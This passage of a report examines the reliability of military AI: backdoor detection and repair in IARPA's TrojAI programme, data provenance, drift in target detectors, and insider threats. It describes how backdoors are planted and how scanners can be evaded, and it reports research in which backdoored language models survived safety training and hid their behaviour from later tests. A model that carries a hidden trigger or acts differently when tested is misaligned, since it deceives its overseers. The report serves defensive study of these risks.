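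So the later training did not remove the backdoor from the 4-billion-parameter model, and seems to have brought it out. A success rate of 12.5% is low compared with the gibberish attack, but an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 74% chance of succeeding at least once. Ordinary testing would have given no warning, because after the later training stages the models never produced the attacker's command without the trigger in the main command-writing test.

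### TrojAI's test of finished models

A buyer who receives a finished model usually can't inspect its training data. In 2019 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced a programme called TrojAI to find out whether a buyer could detect a backdoor from the model alone. IARPA issued the programme's final report, by Reese and colleagues, in January 2026.

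The test teams built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny networks for spotting malicious files to language models with 9 billion parameters. In each round, the competing research teams received some models labeled as clean or trojaned and wrote software to tell the two apart. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then ran that software on hidden models, using machines without internet access so that no researcher could examine a model by hand. In many rounds, NIST also held back another set of models to check whether a team had tuned its software to the hidden test through repeated submissions.

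The organisers made the task harder over time by giving teams fewer example models to learn from. Teams had 1,000 in the first round, in June 2020, and 12 in the first round on language models, in April 2024.

The triggers also became more varied. Early ones were coloured shapes on traffic signs, some of which worked only on one type of sign or in one position. Others were colour filters over the whole picture, which left no patch to find. In the object-detection rounds, a trigger could make the model miss an object. In one photograph of a herd of zebras, the model marked every animal except the one with the patch. A detector could be made to miss a launcher in the same way. In a driving simulation, the trigger was the movement of other objects, which flanked or followed a robot car and made it steer towards an obstacle. An enemy could produce that kind of trigger with vehicles, without any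 access to the robot's software.

TrojAI scored detectors mainly by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen trojaned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

Weight analysis examines a model's internal values, called weights, without running the model. Planting a backdoor changes some of the weights, which can leave statistical traces, such as unusually large values in one layer. A second, much simpler model learns from examples of clean and backdoored models to recognise these traces. A team from the International Computer Science Institute reached an AUC of 0.95 or more in five of seven rounds, which covered malicious software, text and simulated agents. Its AUC was only 0.75 in object detection and 0.72 in a third round on malicious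 software.

The method is fast, but someone must first build a set of comparable models and know which of them have backdoors. It also works less well on large models, where an attacker can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes. Detection is easier if the suspect model was adapted from a public one, because the analyst can subtract the original and look only at the differences, but this helps only if the original is clean.

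Trigger inversion searches for a small change to clean pictures that makes the model switch its answers to one particular class. If a small patch makes the model label every truck an ambulance, the model may have a backdoor. The analyst can then show others what the trigger probably looks like, whereas weight analysis gives only a suspicion score.

The search can be slow because the software may have to try many pairs of classes and many places for the patch. For object detectors, existing scanners took about 50 hours per model, while TrojAI allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, a program from researchers at Purdue University and their partners, concentrated on the most promising pairs and finished in a few hundred seconds. It scored an AUC of 0.926 in the harder object-detection round, where the weight statistics reached 0.75. For text, the same group's PICCOLO scored about 0.9 on 3,839 models.

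Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition. But TrojAI researchers also designed an attack, GRASP, that evades it by smoothing the model's response around the trigger, which makes the trigger harder to find by search. The competition scores are therefore a poor guide to how well the scanners would work against an attacker who has studied them.

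### Natural trojans

A scanner may find a trigger that nobody planted. If nearly all the cows in the training pictures stand on grass, a model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural trojans". An enemy who discovers one can use it like a planted backdoor, for example by surrounding launchers with whatever the model associates with farms.

Natural trojans are false alarms for anyone looking for sabotage, and false alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. Weak models made the problem worse, because a scanner can mistake ordinary misclassification for a backdoor. Ex-Ray, another tool from the Purdue group, checks whether a suspected trigger only exploits differences that already exist between two classes. Adding it to the group's earlier scanner raised accuracy by 17–41%.

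An army deciding whether to use a model might not want to filter these cases out. A patch that makes the model miss launchers is dangerous whether someone planted the weakness or it arose by accident. The origin of the weakness matters more when the army chooses a remedy. Retraining on verified pictures should remove a planted backdoor, but if every cow in those pictures stands on grass, the new model will probably learn the same shortcut of using grass to identify cows.

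### From images to language models

Scanners that worked for images often failed for text. An algorithm can make a pixel slightly redder and see whether the answer moves in the right direction, but no word is halfway between "tank" and "lorry". PICCOLO avoids this problem by replacing each word with a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which the software can adjust gradually. Reese and colleagues write that each new domain took the teams significant work, even where the general idea stayed the same.

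In at least one case, a scanner transferred better within a domain. The scanner, developed for simulated agents in a maze with a fixed layout, reached an AUC of 0.98 without retuning when the obstacles were placed randomly. But a military system such as Maven combines image detectors with language models, so its operators could not rely on a single scanner for both.

The report's summary describes large language models as a "security crisis" and calls traditional detection methods obsolete for them. Some of the results seem at odds with this. One team scored a perfect AUC of 1 in the April 2024 round, and a Purdue program called BAIT won both detection rounds on language models. BAIT looks for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger, using sequences in which each word makes the next one suspiciously likely.

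The perfect score is less impressive in context, because the hidden test had only 12 models and their triggers were easy to expose. One trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a poisoned model given the word "mercury" would complete the phrase. The organisers made the planted behaviour subtler in later rounds. For example, a model might answer a question correctly and then start advertising an invented product.

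Real attackers could use triggers that are harder to find than a fixed phrase. Reese and colleagues describe research in which the trigger was a topic, such as computer science. To find such a trigger, a scanner would have to search through subjects and turns of conversation, and the number of possibilities is practically unlimited. The pessimistic verdict is about triggers of this kind, so good scores on recovering fixed phrases do little to weaken it.

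### Why removal remains unsolved

Throwing away every suspect model is expensive, so in its final year TrojAI also tested repairs. NIST scored them by what it called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack's success removed) × (share of normal ability kept)

If a backdoor worked every time before the repair and 40% of the time afterwards, and the model kept 90% of its ability, the fidelity score would be 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The best entry shown for language models scored 0.52, only modestly better than the 0.45 scored by an example program from NIST. Two other entries damaged their models so badly that the models answered 23% and 25% of questions correctly on a standard four-option multiple-choice exam, no better than guessing. The least damaged models scored about 59%.

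Repairs can work much better when the defenders have found the trigger. In one set of experiments on smaller language models, the Purdue group used recovered triggers to cut the attack's success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. They could measure the improvement because they knew which triggers to test, but the measurement would not have revealed another trigger in the same model.

Removing a backdoor remains an unsolved problem. Training stores the backdoor in the same internal values as the model's useful abilities, so there is no separate part to cut out, and large changes to those values damage both. Smaller changes may leave some of the backdoor in place, and nobody can check without knowing the trigger. Reese and colleagues conclude that the methods they tested can reduce the threat, but that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is free of backdoors.

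Trying to remove a backdoor can make it harder to detect. In the 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*, researchers planted backdoors in language models, and the backdoors survived standard safety training. Training on deliberately provoked bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour from later tests.

Researchers are exploring whether they can remove backdoor triggers they haven't found. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) describes experiments that put eight different backdoors into language models, then trained the models to ignore known triggers to study how this affects the others. The experimenters also trained comparison models on clean text alone, because a backdoor may fade through ordinary forgetting. If unlearning one trigger did weaken unknown ones, a defender could plant a harmless backdoor and then remove it to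 weaken any hidden ones. It would still be difficult to show that this had worked on a trigger nobody knew.

### Provenance, hashes and signatures

It is better to keep poisoned data out in the first place. Provenance is the record of where data or a model came from and who has changed it. If developers discover that a supplier is dishonest, a good record lets them find every picture it delivered and every model trained on those pictures, when they might otherwise have to suspect the whole collection.

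A record is useful only if the files still match it. Developers can check this with cryptographic hashes, which are short strings of characters that software computes from files. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, and with modern hashes nobody knows a practical way to alter a file and keep its hash the same. If developers store the hashes when annotators finish and compare them with new ones computed just before training, they will notice any change made in between.

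An attacker who can alter both the file and its stored hash will escape this check. A digital signature prevents that, as long as the attacker does not have the signer's secret key. The supplier signs the hash with this key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. Developers can sign finished models the same way, so that a unit in the field can check that it received the version that passed the tests.

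Hashes would help against an attack presented at a 2023 security conference and described by Reese and colleagues. Some large training collections are spread over many web domains, or are lists of addresses from which each developer downloads the material. When a domain expires, an attacker can buy it and replace the pictures. A developer who has the original hashes will see that the files have changed and can reject them.

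Hashes and digital signatures cannot detect poisoning that happened before they were applied. If a picture was already poisoned when someone computed its hash, it will pass every later hash check. A signature shows only who vouched for the file, and an employee who is allowed to sign data can also sign poisoned data.

### Filtering the data

Filters look for the poison itself, such as pictures whose labels disagree with those of similar pictures, or web pages that suddenly turn into nonsense. An imperfect filter can still work. In a hypothetical collection of 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, a filter that catches 90% of the poison and wrongly discards 1% of the good text would remove about a million good documents, a loss that a language model developer could tolerate. It would leave 25 poisoned documents, fewer than the 100 that were not enough to corrupt a model in the 2025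 study.

The attacker can respond by writing 2,500 documents, of which the same filter would miss 250. But that is ten times the work, and a large batch may be easier to notice. The filter would catch a smaller share of subtler poison, such as the normal-looking pictures in the paper "Poison Frogs".

Filtering is harder with military sensor data because the data is scarce and the unusual examples are often the valuable ones. A filter may flag the first ten pictures of a launcher under a new kind of netting as outliers. If it discards them, the detector will be worse at finding that launcher, which helps the enemy even if none of the data was poisoned.

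### Retraining from verified data or patching

When developers suspect that a model has a backdoor, they can retrain it completely from verified data or try to patch it. Full retraining discards all the old internal values. It is the stronger remedy because it doesn't require anyone to know the trigger.

Retraining on verified data works only if the poisoned pictures have been removed from the collection. Otherwise, training will plant the backdoor again. The developers also have to start from scratch. In practice they often adapt a ready-made model, and what they call retraining may only repeat that adaptation. BadNets showed that a backdoor in an image model can survive adaptation to a new task, so clean pictures from an army's own drones may not help if the purchased model was poisoned.

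An army can retrain a launcher detector from scratch on a few hundred thousand pictures, though checking every picture could take months. Retraining a large language model is close to impossible for an army, because it doesn't have the training text or, usually, the computers, and nobody has verified the hundreds of billions of words in that text. The army can only switch to another supplier's model, which was also trained on text from the web.

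Patching costs less and usually means training the model further on clean examples, perhaps with the suspected trigger paired with correct answers. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor. The rate depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data; three versions that all worked almost perfectly at first weakened at different rates. A defender doesn't know how the attacker mixed in the poison, so has no obvious point at which to stop training.

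A patch can be reasonable when a unit needs the detector tomorrow and has a second sensor to check it against, but it is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone. A clean scan of the patched model adds some evidence, though how much depends on how common backdoors are and how many the scanner misses. Reese and colleagues recommend combining careful sourcing, provenance checks, input filtering during use and continuous monitoring, since no single safeguard is enough.

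### Documented attacks and feared ones

Most public examples of poisoned models come from researchers. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". TrojAI's researchers ran their detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems.

Cruder attacks have happened. Attackers have uploaded model files that run malicious code when someone opens them, which is ordinary malware. Others have tried to shift what Gmail's spam filter learns to treat as spam. That is data poisoning, but the filter learns continuously from its users' mail, and attackers can send as much mail as they like. A launcher detector that changes only when its developers retrain it is harder to poison than that.

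The report warns of what a backdoor could do in fielded military systems but cites no known case of one. According to the published accounts, the false record in Minab came from neglect, not an attack. The lack of cases is weak evidence of safety, because a backdoor does nothing visible until somebody uses the trigger, and an army that found one would probably classify the discovery. The Pentagon takes the possibility seriously enough to fund research on it through SABER, TrojAI's counterpart at its own research agency, DARPA.

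There are also reasons to doubt that an enemy would choose this method for an image detector. They would have to reach a closed collection of military pictures, probably through a supplier or an insider, then paint the trigger on their vehicles months or years later and hope that nobody had retrained the model on other data in the meantime. An inflatable launcher is cheaper, and they can see whether it looks right. Reaching a language model's training data is much easier, since anyone can publish a web page. The models in Maven now come from several companies, but an attacker would not need to know which one the Pentagon will be using next year, only that it will have learned from public text.

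## Outdated models

A detector trained on clean, correctly labeled pictures can still become outdated through drift, which happens when the seasons, the sensors or the enemy's vehicles change after training.

Models drift, or become less accurate, as the world changes, even when nobody uses them. A detector left unused for two years is as outdated as one that has run every day. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a history of Project Maven, describes drift as a tendency of algorithms to become less accurate with use. But use matters mainly because an enemy who sees which vehicles the strikes hit can work out what the detector finds.

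### What can change

Let x be an input, such as a satellite picture of a vehicle, and let y be the correct answer, launcher or truck. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of picture and answer at a certain place and time. It has two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x)

P(x) describes how common each kind of picture is. P(y | x) is the probability that the vehicle in picture x is a launcher. Training gives the model an estimate of P(y | x), which is usually most accurate for the kinds of picture that were common in the training data. Drift is any change in the joint distribution P(x, y) after training.

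New terrain, a new season or a new camera changes P(x), the distribution of the model's inputs. A launcher's correct label stays the same in snow, but a detector that was never trained on snowy images may not recognise the launcher.

The share of launchers among all vehicles can also change, as in the earlier example, where it fell from 100 per 1,000 vehicles to 20. Engineers can correct the detector's confidence scores for this without retraining the detector. Suppose a score of 80% used to be accurate, meaning the odds were 4:1 that the vehicle was a launcher. The odds that a vehicle is a launcher, before considering its image, have fallen from 1:9 to 1:49. Multiplying 4 by 9/49 gives new odds of about 0.73:1, so the score should now be 42%.

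Engineers can even estimate the new share from the detector's own output. If it still marks 80% of launchers and 5% of trucks, and it now marks 65 vehicles in 1,000, then:

share of launchers = (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 2%

This stops working if the launchers also look different, because the 80% is then out of date.

A change in P(y | x), how likely each label is for a given picture, is the most awkward kind. If the enemy starts hiding launchers inside a common type of civilian truck, the pictures look the same as last year's, but the right label for some of them is now "launcher". The archive's labels for that truck were correct when annotators wrote them, but a model trained on them now learns something false. If 3 in 100 of these trucks carry launchers and nothing on the outside shows which, even the best image model can only give each truck a 3% chance of carrying one. A force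 that relabelled the whole type as launchers would mislabel 97 of every 100 trucks.

### A detector and camouflage netting

A change in the inputs alone can make a model much less accurate. A hypothetical detector correctly identifies 92% of uncovered vehicles and 40% of vehicles under camouflage netting. If one vehicle in ten was under a net when the detector was tested and six in ten are six months later, its overall accuracy falls from about 87% to 61%.

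| | Uncovered vehicles | Netted vehicles | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the test | 90% | 10% | 0.90 × 92 + 0.10 × 40 = 86.8% |
| Six months later | 40% | 60% | 0.40 × 92 + 0.60 × 40 = 60.8% |

The model is unchanged, and so is its accuracy on covered and uncovered vehicles. If the developers reran their old test, they would get 86.8% again, because nine in ten of the test vehicles are still uncovered. The detector's overall accuracy falls by 5.2 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of vehicles covered by netting.

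### An enemy that adapts

Last winter's images are useful this winter because seasons recur, but an enemy has a reason to use whatever the detector handles worst and to switch once the detector improves. In the 2006 Lebanon war, according to Kirichenko (2025), an analyst at the Henry Jackson Society in London, Hezbollah hid its missile launch sites under fire-suppression blankets, and Israeli aircraft could not target them effectively. In Ukraine, both sides use inflatable tanks and false artillery positions.

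Netted vehicles can also become a larger share of the enemy's vehicles even if the enemy adds no nets, because the detector misses them more often and the vehicles it misses survive. Suppose a force faces 900 uncovered vehicles and 100 netted ones, and destroys every vehicle that the invented detector gets right. That leaves 72 uncovered vehicles and 60 netted ones, and the detector is right about only 68% of vehicles in this mix.

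### Knowledge cut-offs in language models

A language model has a knowledge cut-off, the date after which its training data contains no text. If the cut-off is in January and an analyst asks in June which brigade holds a town, the model may name a brigade that left in March. The wording of the answer often doesn't show that it is out of date.

This is only a related case, because developers can often work around it without retraining by having the system look up a current report. The answer is only as current as that report, and a lookup helps less when the model misreads what it finds. For example, if enemy soldiers have started using a new code word for launchers, a model that learned from older text may take the word literally.

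Replacing a language model usually changes the training cut-off. The Pentagon's switch from Claude to models from several companies may have given Maven's users models with different cut-offs, so two models could answer the same question differently even when both are working properly. CSIS quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying in March 2026 that xAI "has some real-time content advantages". But Maven runs on classified networks, where a model can't use new public posts unless someone brings them in.

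### Maven's recognition rates

A change in inputs can make a model less reliable. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that the success rate of Maven's models fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The review does not say whether the success rate accounts for false alarms.

Maven's overall accuracy of about 60% in the 2024 Pentagon data may also depend on how much bad weather the test included. If, for example, a fifth of the pictures came from bad weather and Maven was correct on 30% of those, it would have been correct on 67.5% of the rest. In a month with bad weather half the time, its overall accuracy would then be about 49%.

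The Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer overall rate, and later evidence is mostly anecdotal. In the summer of 2025 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff saw a demonstration of Maven algorithms trained on a large new set of pictures of Chinese ships. The algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, Manson told Bateman. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that sea spray on the lens of a drone boat could make the algorithm lose track of a ship.

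To show that a model has drifted, an evaluator needs an earlier score for the same model, measured in the same way. A low score alone is not enough, because the model may never have worked well in the field. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that Maven's detections were wrong more than half the time during its first deployment, in Somalia. Special operators found the software useless at first and disconnected it. Published accounts of Maven rarely give an earlier score for comparison, and many of them rely on Manson's reporting, so they don't confirm each other independently.

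### Retraining overnight in 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven's models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks, Manson says. US European Command, with help from the 18th Airborne Corps, gathered more satellite images and pressed Microsoft, Amazon and other companies for better algorithms, which they retrained overnight. The new training images included the long line of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv.

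*Point, click, destroy* adds that the algorithms struggled with tanks whose turrets had been blown off. More pictures alone do not solve that problem, because someone first has to decide how to label a wrecked tank, which is still a tank but which there is no reason to strike again.

Kraus reports that by May the corps was frequently passing likely targets to the Ukrainians, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. Those numbers suggest that the staff found the system useful. They don't show how much retraining improved its accuracy, because they count every likely target the corps sent, including any that turned out to be wrong.

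### Small models for Ukrainian drones

Ukrainian companies retrain much smaller models, which run on cheap chips inside drones. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher and former adviser to the Ukrainian government, explains the method in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones*. The companies retrain free public models on classified combat data, often for one sector of the front and one type of drone. Pictures from a high-flying reconnaissance drone may not be suitable for training a low-flying attack drone's model, and the type of camera also matters. The data and the training stay on government computers. Only the finished model leaves them, encrypted so that the Russians cannot easily copy it from a captured drone.

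According to Bondar's 2025 CSIS report, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, AI raises the share of drones that hit their target from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. CSIS attributes the increase to autonomous navigation, which lets a drone fly the last stretch without a radio link, usually after a person has picked the target. The hit rate therefore mostly reflects whether the drone arrived despite jamming, signal delays and tired pilots, and is weak evidence of whether a model can recognise a tank. Nor does it measure the effect of retraining on combat footage, because it does not come from a comparison of old and new versions of one model flown against similar targets.

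How much AI guidance helps also depends on the pilot's skill. CSIS reports that small attack drone missions typically succeed 10–15% of the time, but 30–50% of the time with highly skilled operators. Kirichenko reports an increase from 30–50% to about 80% with AI. AI guidance therefore seems to multiply a typical pilot's success rate by five or more, but only roughly double an expert's.

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* concluded in June 2025 that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale. One Ukrainian manufacturer, after almost two years of testing, described the technology as still "raw" and said that the cameras on attack drones could not recognise targets 500 metres away. Footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 drone locking onto an armoured vehicle, then turning away at the last moment and hitting a pile of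 debris.

CSIS gives an average recognition range of 1 km in combat, twice the distance at which that manufacturer's cameras failed. The two accounts may describe different cameras, and drone makers supplied much of the evidence for both. The hit rates in the two accounts are easier to reconcile. Of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine bought in 2024, 10,000 had AI, so a few units could have had excellent results while most of the front saw no change.

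Camouflage was still a problem in March 2026. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. He considers it effective in massive offensives, where vehicles are out in the open. As with the invented detector, a buyer would need to know the mix of targets to make much use of either statement.

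CSIS writes that Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their recognition models to keep up with decoys and camouflage, but doesn't say exactly how often. It reports that the team behind Zvook, a network of acoustic sensors that identifies drones and missiles by their sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone for training. The team then updates all the stations remotely.

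### Monitoring without correct answers

The easiest way to look for drift is to compare incoming pictures with those from the original test. Software reduces each picture to a few numbers, such as its brightness or the size of the objects in it, and checks whether their distribution has changed. A common tool is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For brightness, it measures the share of pictures darker than a given level in each set, and finds the level at which the two shares differ most. If 30% of the original pictures and 70% of this week's are darker than some level, the gap at that level is 40 percentage points. With n pictures in each set, chance alone produces a largest gap of more than about 136 × √(2/n) percentage points only 5% of the time. This limit is 19 points for 100 pictures and 1.9 for 10,000.

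A headquarters that processes thousands of pictures a day will therefore get alarms about tiny differences, many of them harmless, such as a region with redder roofs. The check can also miss a harmful change that the chosen numbers don't reflect, such as netting, which may hardly affect a picture's average brightness. It can't find the civilian trucks with launchers inside, because their pictures have not changed.

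Counting the launchers the detector marks is just as easy, but it doesn't show why the count has fallen. If the hypothetical detector finds launchers at the rates in the table, a staff that used to see 868 of every 1,000 launchers now sees 608. The map looks the same whether the enemy has covered its launchers or withdrawn 30% of them.

The staff can also monitor the model's confidence without extra work. If the detector is unsure about netted vehicles, its average confidence will fall as netting spreads, giving the staff a reason to investigate. But if it confidently labels a netted launcher as a truck, its confidence may not fall at all, so steady confidence is poor evidence that the detector is still accurate. The Air Force's experimental model of 2021 was usually wrong and still very confident.

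### How many labelled pictures

To find out whether accuracy has fallen, analysts have to take a random sample of recent pictures, establish what each one really shows, and compare this with the detector's answers. The sample will rarely match the true accuracy exactly. The typical size of the error, called the standard error, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true accuracy and n is the number of pictures. For an accuracy of 86.8% and 100 pictures, it is 3.4 percentage points.

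Suppose the staff sound an alarm when a sample of 100 scores below 80.2%, about two standard errors below the old accuracy. If nothing has changed, the alarm will sound by chance about once in 40 samples. If accuracy has fallen to 60.8%, the alarm is practically certain. But if it has fallen by only 3 points, to 83.8%, the alarm will sound about one time in six.

With 1,000 pictures the standard error is 1.1 points, so the staff can set the alarm at 84.7%. They will then catch the 3-point drop about four times in five. This assumes they know the old accuracy exactly. If they estimated the 86.8% from a test of similar size, both tests need about twice as many pictures.

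Analysts learn more if they sort the sample into uncovered and netted vehicles. If the detector is still correct for 92% of uncovered vehicles and 40% of netted ones, only the proportion of netted vehicles has changed, and the staff can estimate the detector's accuracy in each sector from the amount of netting there. If its accuracy on netted vehicles has fallen to 25%, the enemy has probably found better nets.

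The sample must include pictures in which the detector marked nothing, because analysts who check only the boxes will find false alarms but not missed launchers. Checking unmarked vehicles makes the work much slower. In the first example with 1,000 vehicles, the detector left 875 unmarked, 20 of which were launchers, so an analyst who checked 100 of the unmarked vehicles would expect to find only two or three launchers.

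### Missing answers in war

On a training ground, someone can check the model's answer by walking over and looking under the camouflage net. In a war, the vehicle may be 50 km behind enemy lines, and it has driven off or burned by the time anyone can get there. If the correct answers take three weeks to arrive, the staff are measuring how accurate the model was three weeks ago.

The answers a force does get are a biased sample. It looks most closely at the places it has struck, many of which it struck because the detector marked something there.

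According to CSIS, Zvook worked well enough that the Ukrainians came to switch on many of their radars mainly in response to its alerts, since a radar that transmits all the time invites attack. The radars can therefore confirm or refute an alert much more easily than they can reveal a drone that Zvook's microphones missed. If a new, quieter drone appeared, the radars that might have noticed it could be off.

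Other sources can fill part of the gap. Civilians in Ukraine report the drones and missiles they see through a phone app called ePPO, which has about 200,000 active users. If people reported a drone that Zvook had not detected, engineers could study the missed detection, though these reports would come mostly from populated areas at times when people are awake. For launchers, a staff can send a second drone, use a different sensor, or keep a small random set of unmarked places under observation. Each of these takes aircraft and analysts away from the search for targets.

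### Choosing what to retrain on

Retraining a model requires new, labelled images. Training a single Maven algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*. If labelling one image takes a minute, ten annotators would need about 17 hours each, plus the time needed to collect the images. Adapting an existing model can take far fewer images, and Bondar says Ukrainian companies have learned to train small models on very small datasets.

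If the enemy's vehicles look different, the developers can add recent pictures and keep the old ones. If the meaning of a picture has changed, they also have to relabel or remove old pictures, or the model will keep learning the old answer. They need to check pictures from the front too, because an enemy may have planted some of them.

More pictures cannot supply information that a sensor never recorded. If a net hides everything that distinguishes a launcher from a truck, a model trained on a million netted vehicles still won't be able to distinguish them reliably. A different sensor may help. The American company Skydio has sent about 1,000 drones to Ukraine, and CSIS reports that the thermal camera on its newer drone can show whether a vehicle was recently active. That could rule out some decoys, though it wouldn't prove that a vehicle is a launcher.

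### Losing earlier skills

Developers often continue training the existing model because this is faster than starting again. If they use only pictures of netted vehicles, the training program changes internal values that the model also needs to recognize uncovered vehicles. Engineers call the resulting loss of ability catastrophic forgetting.

Suppose the retrained detector correctly identifies 75% of netted vehicles, up from 40%, but only 80% of uncovered ones, down from 92%. In the sector where 60% of vehicles are under nets, accuracy rises from 60.8% to 77%. In a sector that still has the old mix, it falls from 86.8% to 79.5%. The new version is better only where more than about a quarter of the vehicles are netted, so installing it everywhere would lower accuracy for units in sectors below that share.

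Mixing old pictures into the new training data reduces the loss. Militaries can also keep a separate model for each sector, as the Ukrainians often do, but someone then has to make sure that a unit switches models when it changes sectors.

### Testing and delivering the new version

Developers should test the retrained model again, because the old score belongs to a different version. They should score it on old and recent pictures separately, with results for each group of vehicles. Two frames from the same drone flight can be nearly identical, so if one is used for training and the other for testing, the model will get credit for recognising a scene it has already seen. It is safer to test on flights that took place after the last training picture was taken.

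The new version then has to reach the units that use it. Zvook's team can update its stations remotely, and Maven's staff in 2022 were working with satellite pictures and commercial cloud computers. A drone in a crate near the front has no network connection, so someone has to install the new model by hand before the drone takes off. A ship keeping radio silence may have to wait until it returns to port. Different units will therefore use different versions for a while, and a warning about the old version's errors will help only people who know which version they have.

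The Pentagon has had trouble with this step. Manson told Bateman that the algorithms for its autonomous drones were never delivered on time and that fitting them to many different types of drone was very difficult. Some drone manufacturers did not want Maven's algorithms because they had their own, although Manson understands that those were trained on less data.

Someone also has to remain responsible for the model. Google let its Maven contract end in 2019, but the Pentagon kept using Google's algorithms, which another company maintained. Kraus reports that Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. After such a purchase, a detector would still run and its output would look the same to users, but nobody would be collecting new pictures for it.

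Even a well-run programme can be too slow to keep its models current. If the enemy changes its camouflage every four weeks and a new version of the detector takes three weeks to reach the unit, the detector is up to date for one week in four. Without any improvement in the model, cutting the delay to one week would raise that to three weeks in four.

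## Insider compromise

Every time a force retrains a detector, annotators, engineers and administrators handle its data and files. They need that access to do their jobs, but any of them can use it to damage or leak the model.

### Who counts as an insider

In October 2011, President Obama ordered US agencies with classified networks to set up programmes against insider threats, and created a task force to write the standards. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) defines an insider as any person with authorised access to a US government resource, such as information, equipment, a network or a building, and an insider threat as the threat that such a person will use this access, "wittingly or unwittingly, to do harm to the security of the United States".

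*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) divides the definition into two parts: the person has authorised access, and the person uses it to do something that can damage national security. The definition doesn't require malice, so it covers an administrator who installs the wrong model by accident as well as one who does it for a bribe. Ignoring motive makes sense for protecting the system, since the unit in the field gets the wrong model either way, but a commander still needs to know the motive to decide whether to retrain the administrator or call the police.

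The National Insider Threat Task Force's examples of harm include espionage, leaks and the "loss or degradation of departmental resources or capabilities", and one of its fact sheets also lists sabotage. A detector that has stopped finding launchers would count as a degraded capability. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, covers harm to the integrity, confidentiality and availability of an organisation's data. An insider can damage a detector's integrity by altering the model, its confidentiality by leaking the model, and its availability by deleting the model or switching it off.

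An outsider with stolen credentials can do the same damage as an insider. If a foreign hacker logs in with an engineer's password, the system accepts any command the engineer could give and logs it under the engineer's name. But the engineer can change the password, and a physical security key would probably have kept the hacker out. A dishonest engineer has the key, and DISA's *Mission Assurance for Senior Leaders*, a Pentagon training aid, points out that ordinary access controls don't stop people who already have access. Insiders also know things a hacker can't get from a password, such as which reviewer approves everything on a Friday afternoon.

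People who have left an organisation are harder to classify. INSA (2015), a US association for the intelligence and national security industry, defines insiders to include anyone who "once had" authorised access. That definition covers a developer who resigned last year but whose account still works. It is less clear whether the task force's wording does, because the developer's access is no longer authorised.

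### What each role can reach

Annotators can teach a detector a wrong answer, such as "truck" for a new type of launcher. If they also label the test pictures, the detector will pass the test despite the mistake. They can also leak the pictures and the labelling instructions, which would show an enemy what the sensors record and which objects the detector is trained to find. But each annotator handles only some of the pictures. If a team of 20 sends every picture to two members chosen at random, a lone saboteur's wrong labels will show up as disagreements, and two saboteurs working together would both receive only about one picture in 190.

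Data engineers collect the pictures, discard bad ones and prepare the rest for training. They can leave out every picture of a launcher under a new kind of net, and an auditor who relabels the remaining pictures will find nothing wrong. They can also replace files before anyone computes the hashes that would reveal a later change, or loosen the filter for poisoned data. The detector would then be poor at finding whatever the engineer chose, or would contain a backdoor. Data engineers can usually copy the whole collection as well.

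Model developers write the training program, choose which version to release and often run the tests. They can plant a trigger without touching the data by editing the model's weights or its structure; Reese and colleagues list both routes. A developer who knows the test pictures can make sure the sabotage doesn't lower the model's score, or train on those pictures so that a poor model passes. Developers can also leak the weights and internal reports that list the model's weaknesses.

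System administrators control the accounts, the servers and the files on them, and may know nothing about machine learning. After testing, an administrator can install a different model, edit a record in the target database or give another account more rights. The same administrator may also run the software that checks signatures and keeps the logs. Administrators can also lock others out. Pistillo and colleagues cite Terry Childs, San Francisco's principal network engineer, who had legitimate control of the city's fibre-optic network and denied others administrative control over parts of it.

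Operators usually can't change the model, but they can upload false documents, dismiss correct alerts and approve recommendations they know to be wrong. The effect normally stays within one headquarters, but it can spread if developers use the operators' corrections as new training labels. Each operator then becomes an annotator, perhaps without a second person labelling the same picture. An operator who leaks the recommendations shows the enemy which launchers the force has found and, by omission, which ones it has missed.

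### Leaked weights and training data

Leaking a detector's weights can make it less effective even if its outputs stay the same. An enemy with a copy of the weights can photograph a launcher under each of its camouflage nets and run the pictures through the model overnight to find which nets prevent detection.

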